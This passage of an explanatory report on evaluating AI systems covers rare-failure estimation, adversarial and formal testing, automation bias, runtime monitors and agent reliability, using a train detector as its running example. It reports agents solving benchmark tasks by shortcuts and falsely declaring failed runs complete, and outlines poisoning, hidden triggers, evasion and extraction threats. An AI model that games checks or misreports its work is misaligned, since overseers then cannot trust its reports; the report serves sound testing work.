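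About nine out of ten studies of 10,000 trials will then contain no miss in snow and will report a rate of about 10^-6 with an error of 10 percent, although the true rate is four times as high. In most of the remaining studies, a single miss in snow will receive a weight of 0.3 and raise the estimate to about 31 × 10^-6. The average over many studies is correct, but hardly any single study gives an estimate close to the true rate, and the company can't tell from the usual result that its estimate is wrong.

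*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) used a test problem with three separate failure regions. One sampler, which adapted to the failures it had already found, missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Another, which explored more widely, was more likely to find it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models, where a sampler can produce many more harmful answers and still miss the ones that the original model is most likely to give.

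Other search methods cannot estimate a failure rate, but they can help check the sampler. The company can take every failure that its fuzzers and engineers have found and calculate how often the sampler would have generated something similar. If a failure is reasonably likely in service but the sampler would almost never generate similar failures, the sampler has a gap. This check cannot reveal regions that every method has missed, and searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

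### Errors in the simulator

Most of these searches need thousands of runs, many of which end in collisions, so they take place in simulators. DoD wants testers to check how faithfully a simulator represents the system and its environment. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, warns that tests in controlled environments give overly optimistic results and that tests in the open can endanger bystanders.

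Restaging scenes with dummies, as for synthetic images, can expose a simulator that makes the detector look worse than it is. An error that makes the detector look better is more dangerous and harder to find. Suppose the company restages 300 scenes that the detector passed in simulation, and the detector finds the dummy every time. Up to about 1 percent of simulated successes could still be misses in reality, so the real miss rate could be close to 1 percent even if importance sampling gives 10^-6. A few hundred physical tests can expose a bad simulator, but they cannot confirm a miss rate as low as 10^-6.

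The company learns more from each run if it compares measurements instead of passes and failures. It can record the train's distance from the dummy when the detector first reports it, both on the track and in the simulator. If that distance is consistently 40 metres shorter on the track, a few dozen runs will show the difference, even if the train stops in time in all of them.

Small errors in a simulator can also greatly change the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a collision requires a position error of more than five standard deviations in one direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about three times in 10 million. If the real standard deviation is 20 percent larger than the company assumed, an error that large happens about 15 times in a million, roughly 50 times as often. The error margin from importance sampling does not include this simulator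 error, because it only measures the uncertainty from using a finite number of trials.

Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as a specification instead of measuring the truck's real sensor noise, reasoning that a sensor that meets the specification should perform at least as well. This is sensible for the size of the errors but less so for their pattern. The score adds up errors as if each moment were independent, but sun glare may make a camera err in the same direction for several seconds. The simulation also represented sensor error only by shifting the other vehicle's position, so it could not show what the truck does when its sensors miss a vehicle entirely.

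### Testing against adversaries

DoD requires realistic survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include evasion, data poisoning, extraction and interrogation (querying a system to obtain information from it).

Assessors start with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can reach. It determines which attacks are worth testing, as Smith and colleagues explain. For the train, it might include three people:

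- **A vandal** can leave objects beside the track but cannot touch the software. The assessors test evasion by staging unusual objects and clothing in front of a real train.
- **An employee of the firm that labels the images** can alter the training data. The assessors plant a harmless marker in a copy of the data and see whether the supplier's checks find it.
- **A competitor** can send images to the detector and read its answers. The assessors measure how much of the model or its training data an outsider could reconstruct with the number of queries the system allows.

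The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, says that testing for every hidden trigger an attacker might have planted is intractable. It proposes that testers simulate such an attack and check whether a runtime monitor detects the change in behaviour. It adds that ordinary software and network vulnerabilities are frequently a bigger threat than attacks on the learning. An assessment that covers only attacks on the learning, such as strange clothing, may miss ordinary flaws such as an open maintenance port.

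Withstanding known attacks is weak evidence that the detector will withstand new ones. If attacks were random draws from a fixed population and the detector withstood 50 published attacks, the zero-failure bound would limit the attack success rate to about 6 percent. But the next attacker can study the detector and its defences before designing an attack, and the developers may have trained the detector on the same 50. The National Academies expect attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as network attacks did in the early 2000s.

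A more defensible conclusion is that a team with a certain level of skill and access tried for a certain time and failed. This at least gives the company some idea of how much effort an attack would take. A new technique could make an attack much easier, so the assessment needs a date and a plan for repeating it.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within a limit stated in advance. The usual claim is that a network's answer remains the same for every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a particular input $x_0$:

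$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon: \quad \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0)$$

For an image, this means that every colour value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, in any combination. There are too many such images to test one by one, so verifiers calculate a range for the values each artificial neuron can take and pass these ranges through the network. If the score for "person" ends up between 0.6 and 0.9 and the score for "empty track" between 0.1 and 0.4, no image within the limit can change the answer. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

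The annual competition shows this method's progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe.

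| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

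The difficulty of proving a property depends on more than the network's size. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, some of which let only a single pixel change, but left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers with under 100,000 parameters. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Even the largest network in the competition is tiny compared with large language models.

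Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes was right for 83.5 percent of the test images. For 66.0 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 of 255 levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Neither network is accurate enough for a train that needs to miss at most 1 person in 10,000.

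Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the detector is safe in use. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one recorded image, and a new image of a passenger on the track will not be in any of those neighbourhoods. A change of 2 levels per pixel does not cover a person turning sideways or snow starting to fall. One set of problems in the competition allows a camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, but at 80 km/h the train moves more than two metres between images. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so if the detector misses someone in the original image, the verifier may prove that it misses them throughout the neighbourhood.

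Verifiers are also software and have their own faults. In the 2026 competition, the judges recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so when an answer is very close to the boundary, the computer's result can differ from the proof's.

Formal verification is more useful for networks with a few physical inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in the table have five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state a property for a whole range of situations instead of a single recorded one. Another set of problems covers every state of a simple control system within fixed limits, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The rail company could use formal verification in this way on a small network that calculates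 braking force from speed and distance, but not on the detector, because nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a person.

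## Testing the whole system with its operators

A proof or test score for a network applies only to the network. Whether the train stops in time also depends on the camera, the alarm threshold, the surrounding software and, on trains that still have drivers, what the driver does when the alarm sounds. Any of these can make the whole system perform much worse, or sometimes better, than one would expect from the network's score.

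### How a good score gets lost

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model silently at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The model ranked cases as well as it had on the old images, with an AUC of 0.98 both times. But it flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks.

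Results also depend on the sensor. On older images, the same model flagged 6.3 percent of women examined with one scanner and 10.9 percent of those examined with a newer scanner from the same manufacturer.

The software that delivers a model's alarms can make them less useful. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what clinicians experience. Many hospitals let staff mute alarms. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and that muting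 then hides the later alarm that matters. The hospitals had not adapted the model to their own patients, and doing so might have improved all three figures.

When one model depends on another, their errors add up. If the train's detector misses 1 person in 10,000, and a second model then wrongly classifies 1 in 500 of the people detected as safely off the track, the system fails for about 21 people in 10,000, which is 21 times the limit that the detector meets on its own.

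### Fifty false alarms for every true one

Imagine a scanner at the entrance to a nuclear plant. One bag in 1,000 contains a forbidden item. The scanner detects 99 percent of these items and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless bags. Of 100,000 bags, 100 contain an item and the scanner flags 99 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless bags, or about 50 for every true alarm. The probability that a flagged bag contains an item is

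$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

Even with perfect detection, there would be 50 false alarms for every true one. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

A guard who waved every flagged bag through would be right 98 percent of the time, so guards may well stop looking carefully. If they properly check only half of the flagged bags, the system finds 49.5 percent of the items. A less sensitive scanner that detects 90 percent of items but flags only 0.5 percent of harmless bags produces between five and six false alarms per true one. If guards properly check 90 percent of the bags it flags, the system finds 81 percent of the items. These checking rates are hypothetical, and a real plant would have to measure them.

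*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, and that operators who experience many false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. Researchers call this loss of response the "cry wolf" effect. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, care providers answered a larger share of alarms when the researchers reduced the number of alarms by adjusting the settings to the patient. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings once the experiment included false alarms, but some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

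Real ratios can be much worse than 50 to 1. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a computer security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or between 2 and 13 a day, were true attacks. Tuttle and colleagues found a lower ratio, 24 false alarms per true one, when they judged each prediction separately. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to workload as well as to the model's failings.

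### Designing a test with users

Suppose the rail company first uses its detector to warn drivers, who decide whether to brake. An operational test has to measure the driver and the detector together.

The participants should be ordinary drivers, including inexperienced ones, not the engineers who built the warning. They should drive full shifts, some at night, with their usual radio calls and timetable. Each driver should complete comparable runs with and without the detector, and half should start without it so that practice does not favour either condition. The main results are the outcomes the company cares about, such as how far from the person the train starts to brake and how often it stops needlessly.

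Testers also measure workload and trust, because a system that works for an hour may exhaust its users over a shift. Questionnaires record what drivers think of the detector, but drivers' behaviour is more informative, especially how quickly they respond and how often they accept correct and incorrect outputs. Trust is well calibrated when people accept most of the correct outputs and few of the wrong ones. Testers have not settled on a set of measures for this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

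A detector that rarely errs will probably make no mistakes during the test, so testers have to insert some. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each doctor prescribed two drugs for six patients with sepsis, first alone and then after seeing what looked like an AI's recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous, with extreme doses. Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations, but also 29 percent of the safe ones. The figure for dangerous recommendations rises to 92 percent if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count.

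Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked more at dangerous recommendations than at safe ones but did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They may have recognised the doses as extreme without investigating why. If so, they might miss a subtler error.

It is hard to decide how often to insert errors. If a third of the outputs are wrong, participants soon become suspicious, whereas a driver who has heard only correct warnings for two years may not be. But the test takes too long if errors are as rare as in service. The rail company could hide a few errors in many weeks of simulator shifts, though even that would be an easier test of vigilance than real service. It should insert silent failures as well as false alarms, because when the system misses a person, the driver has to notice them without any prompt.

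Repeated trials with the same driver also provide less information than their number suggests. If $m$ is the number of trials per driver and $\rho$ the correlation between one driver's results, $N$ trials are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty drivers with ten inserted errors each give 200 trials, but with $\rho = 0.2$ they are worth only 71. Even if the drivers caught every error, the zero-failure bound would allow them to miss about 4 percent.

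### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

Some of the strongest evidence about a whole system comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this method or to screening with AI. The software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists based on its estimated risk, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), report the trial's results.

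| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because a screening method that saves work by overlooking tumours should produce more of them. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20 percent, so the AI method passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

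The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had about 420 known cancers against 355 in the other group. Random assignment should give both groups similar numbers of tumours, so the AI probably found many cancers that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screening, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Many of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early may well help.

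The trial is strong evidence because it measured patient outcomes after radiologists had seen the AI's output and made their decisions. A poor threshold, a confusing display or radiologists who relied too much on the software would have affected the results. The number of readings by radiologists fell by 44.2 percent without a detectable loss of safety.

The same features limit how far the result transfers. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of one product, Transpara, in one region with radiologists used to double reading. A new version, another scanner or a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would make a different system. The trial also cannot separate the effect of assigning fewer readers from that of highlighting suspicious areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* provides some evidence that AI can help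 elsewhere. In this study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, radiologists found 17.6 percent more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

### When readers overrule the model

Much of a model's advantage can disappear once people review its output, as happened with the model that Kelly and colleagues tested. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms of about 45,600 women in England and replaced the second human reader with the AI. When the screening centre's rules required arbitration, a pair of human readers made the final decision. The sensitivities are all low because the study counted cancers that appeared within 39 months.

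| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers flagged after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration cut the AI's lead in sensitivity from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2. The readers overruled 93 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. They often had some reason to, because in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place. In 24 others it had marked only the cancer. The readers also removed thousands of false alarms, so a hospital could not simply drop arbitration. Replacing a reader with the AI increased the number of arbitrations by 53 percent, which offset part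 of the work saved.

### Does a human in the loop make failures tolerable?

People also make the opposite mistake of following automated advice despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

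The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better alone. Their lower score combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates these two effects in pathology. In 560 assessments with AI support, experts corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and changed a right one to a wrong one 38 times, an automation bias rate of about 7 percent.

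Such rates depend heavily on the task and the interface. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found automation bias of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Experience helps, but experienced people can still be misled. In an older study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

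Better interfaces can reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received AI recommendations, half of them wrong. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Three other language models produced the rating, so it may fail on cases that mislead all of them. (Letting the model withhold uncertain answers has its own cost: *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports more false negatives.)

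Whether a human in the loop makes a model's failures tolerable depends on how many of them the person catches. If the model fails with probability $q$ and the person catches a share $c$ of its failures, the system fails with probability $q(1-c)$. If the person catches 83 percent, as in the intensive-care study, a model that fails once in 100 uses gives a system that fails about once in 590. To reach 1 in 10,000, the person would have to catch 99 percent. The doctors in that study fell well short of this, even though the errors were extreme and nobody was rushing them.

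A human check is most useful when the person has time, can see the evidence independently and can recognise the error. The train driver often meets none of these conditions. At night the driver may not see a person until they are 60 metres away, which is too late, and if the model misses the person, there is no alarm for the driver to check. Human review can make an unreliable model useful for unhurried decisions, but it cannot by itself justify a high-consequence use. The company would need to measure how often drivers catch the kinds of failure that matter.

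### Runtime assurance

A machine can take over the checking when someone can express the danger as a simple limit. Suppose a learned model controls the train's speed to save energy. A separate program calculates how far the train would travel before stopping, from its speed $v$, its deceleration $a$ and the delay $t$ before the brakes act:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 80 km/h, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of one second, the stopping distance $d$ is about 270 metres. If the next red signal is closer than $d$ plus a safety margin, the program cuts the power and applies the brakes. Engineers can verify a rule this short by reading it and by formal proof, and they can test the brakes conventionally.

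This arrangement greatly reduces what testers must establish about the learned model. Let the tolerable rate of passing a red signal be 10^-7 per hour. If the model had to meet this alone, it would need 30 million hours without a failure, or 150 years for a fleet that runs 200,000 hours a year. Now suppose that the monitor and brakes fail at most once in 10,000 times when the train needs them. The learned model may then call on them once in 1,000 hours, because

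$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

Testers need only about 3,000 hours without an intervention to support that rate with 95 percent confidence, and the fleet covers that in less than a week. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is harder to support because it has to hold in the situations where the model misbehaves, not just on average. If the model tends to drive too fast on icy rails, the monitor will intervene mostly when the brakes are weakest.

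The Department of Defense also lists verifying that the combination doesn't behave badly in ways that neither part does alone, such as switching rapidly back and forth, and that it works with the power and cooling available. If a person serves as the backup, testers have to check attention, fatigue, response time and bias. The extra parts also make it harder to find out why the system performed badly. A monitor with a generous safety margin may intervene so often that the learned model brings little benefit.

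### When no safe backup exists

Runtime assurance needs a backup that is safe in the situation where it takes over. A train can usually stop, although stopping in a burning tunnel may be worse than continuing. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. In military targeting, a weapon can sometimes hold fire, but a ship that does so during a missile attack may lose its crew. When a mission is impossible without AI, the Department of Defense treats the AI model as a critical technology element, and assessors must judge its maturity.

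A planned backup can also come too late. If a driver who has been idle for hours needs ten seconds to understand the situation and take over, a train moving at 80 km/h travels 222 metres before braking starts. Or the backup may depend on the camera that has just failed.

Sometimes a monitor is hard to build because nobody can write the danger as a simple limit. The rail company's lidar can trigger the brakes for any large object ahead, but no short rule identifies a person lying between the rails under fresh snow. For those encounters, the train's safety still depends on the detector's own miss rate, so the company still needs its 29,956 encounters without a miss.

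## Testing general-purpose models and agents

The train's detector performs one task on one kind of input. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any request, and an agent built on such a model also takes actions, such as running programs or changing records. DoD's December 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, both of which developers use to build agents, until test procedures mature.

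DoD had not updated the manual by July 2026. The department, by then renamed the Department of War, still showed the manual's original date and no changes in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. Almost 1.7 million people were by then using the military's generative AI service (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has worked on guidance for generative AI, but federal auditors found that it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

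### When there is no single right answer

Suppose the rail company wants an agent to manage track repairs. The agent reads fault reports, closes a stretch of line, sends a crew and reopens the line when the crew has left. A fault report can contain anything a person might type, so nobody can list the operating conditions as they could for a camera. Several repair plans may be equally good, so testers cannot just compare the agent's plan with a stored answer. They cannot replay old records either, because the agent may close a different line from the one closed in the records, which would change what happens next. The company therefore needs a simulated railway that responds to what the agent does.

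Testers also have to choose what to score. A program can easily check whether the fault has been repaired and the line is open at the end. But an agent that reopened the line with the crew still on it would pass that check if no train happened to come. To catch that, testers must examine every action. A program can check each action against a few hard rules, such as never reopening a line before the crew reports that it is clear. People or a second model must judge the rest, and both make mistakes.

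Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can contain serious faults even when every task has a definite answer. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They found 15 errors, such as wrong entries in the answer key, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the result from an existing file. These faults were hard to find until agents became good enough to run into them.

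On the corrected version, one agent solved all 39 tasks. By the zero-failure bound, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7 percent. The results also depended heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 51 percent with another. The rail company therefore has to test the combination of model and scaffold it intends to use.

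### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators usually report the share of benchmark questions that a model answered correctly, with a margin of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that this number can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions from which the benchmark's questions supposedly came.

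The difference matters because a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it answers question $i$ correctly, and suppose that testers put each of $n$ questions to it $K$ times. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of generalized accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nK}}$$

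The first term reflects the luck of which questions are in the benchmark, and the second reflects the model's inconsistency from run to run. Benchmark accuracy has only the second term, because its questions are fixed. Take two invented models that both score 80 percent on 100 questions, with ten runs of each question:

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model X: always right on 80 questions, always wrong on 20 | 80%, no error | 80% ± 8 points |
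| Model Y: right 80% of the time on every question | 80% ± 2.5 points | 80% ± 2.5 points |

More runs would make the estimate for Model Y more precise but would not help with Model X, which needs to be tested on new questions. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who picks the model with the higher score may be choosing the one that happened to suit the benchmark's questions.

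NIST also recommends a method that is common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model $m$ an ability $a_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$, and assumes that

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i$$

with difficulties that follow a bell curve. Fitting this to many models at once uses the fact that they all faced the same questions. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, which evaluators can check only in part.

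On a benchmark of hard science questions, the fitted difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Testers who ask experts for the hardest cases may therefore miss the ones on which the model fails. The method also shows whether errors are spread across many questions or concentrated in a few. The models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, their results were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question.

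For a high-consequence use, even generalized accuracy measures performance on the wrong population of questions. Benchmark questions are not a random sample of a railway's fault reports or a commander's requests, and no statistical model can correct for a kind of request that the benchmark lacks. The tester's uncertainty about accuracy in actual use is therefore at least as wide as the interval around generalized accuracy.

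### NIST's draft practices

In January 2026, NIST also issued AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and preliminary. The guide covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the guide was still a draft in June.

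*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton researchers who study agent reliability, endorses the draft's structure and its advice to publish run transcripts and qualify claims. It mainly criticizes the draft for concentrating on what models can do and for treating the number of runs per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want testers to reword instructions, inject faults, ask agents how confident they are, and report the worst outcomes alongside the average.

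Claims about high-consequence uses require repeated runs of the same task, despite the added cost. Even if a system completes a task five times without failure, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A single run provides even weaker evidence.

### Two agents that both succeed 90 percent of the time

Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their tasks. The first has a 10 percent chance of failing each time it runs any task, so its chance of succeeding ten times in a row on one task is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. The rail company can find the tasks the second agent fails and give them to a person, but it can't do the same for the first agent, which could fail on any task.

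This advantage depends on recognising in advance which tasks the agent will fail. If the company gives each agent ten new tasks chosen at random, both have a 35 percent chance of completing them all. Consistency is therefore more useful in repetitive work than in work where every request is new.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics for such differences, which they group under four properties that engineers require of aircraft, reactors and cars:

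| Property | What testers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
| Robustness | How much performance drops after tool failures, changes in data formats and rewordings of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
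| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The second agent above scores 1 and the first about 0.64. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

An early version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covered 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. The current version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and corrects an error in the consistency calculation. The models did general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

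Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

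The overall reliability score is a debatable summary. It penalizes an agent for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which may be harmless. It also omits safety, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the rest. Rabanser and colleagues therefore have good reason to report safety separately, but a score that omits it is a poor basis for approving the repair agent. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

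### Newer results on agents

Evaluations from autumn 2026 confirm that a single run can be misleading. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and compared the results with the scores on record. The score changed on 18 percent of tasks for the most consistent model and 46 percent for the least consistent. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the changes barely showed in the average score. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed in all five runs instead of at least one.

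The best model on average may also be the wrong choice. On the difficult software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6 percent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 also earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra earned them in all five runs on more tasks (15 against 9). Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would choose Claude Opus 5.5, whereas the repair agent's first attempt has to be right.

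Measured robustness depends on how severe the test is. Rabanser and colleagues found that tool failures and new data formats had little effect, but *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a much larger effect from adding hazards to an agent's environment. The success rate of the five models that did best in clean environments fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent. Retrying would not have solved most of the failed tasks. Even when one success in four attempts counted as solving a task, 12 of 13 models solved a smaller share of tasks with hazards than they did in a single attempt without them. The hazards also changed the ranking, moving GPT-6 Astra from fifth place to first.

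Testers also cannot rely on agents to report their own failures. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each run. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their ratings separated successes from failures no better than guessing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten somewhat older models in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. If the repair agent did the same, it would report that an unsafe line was safe.

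### Sixteen correct answers in a row

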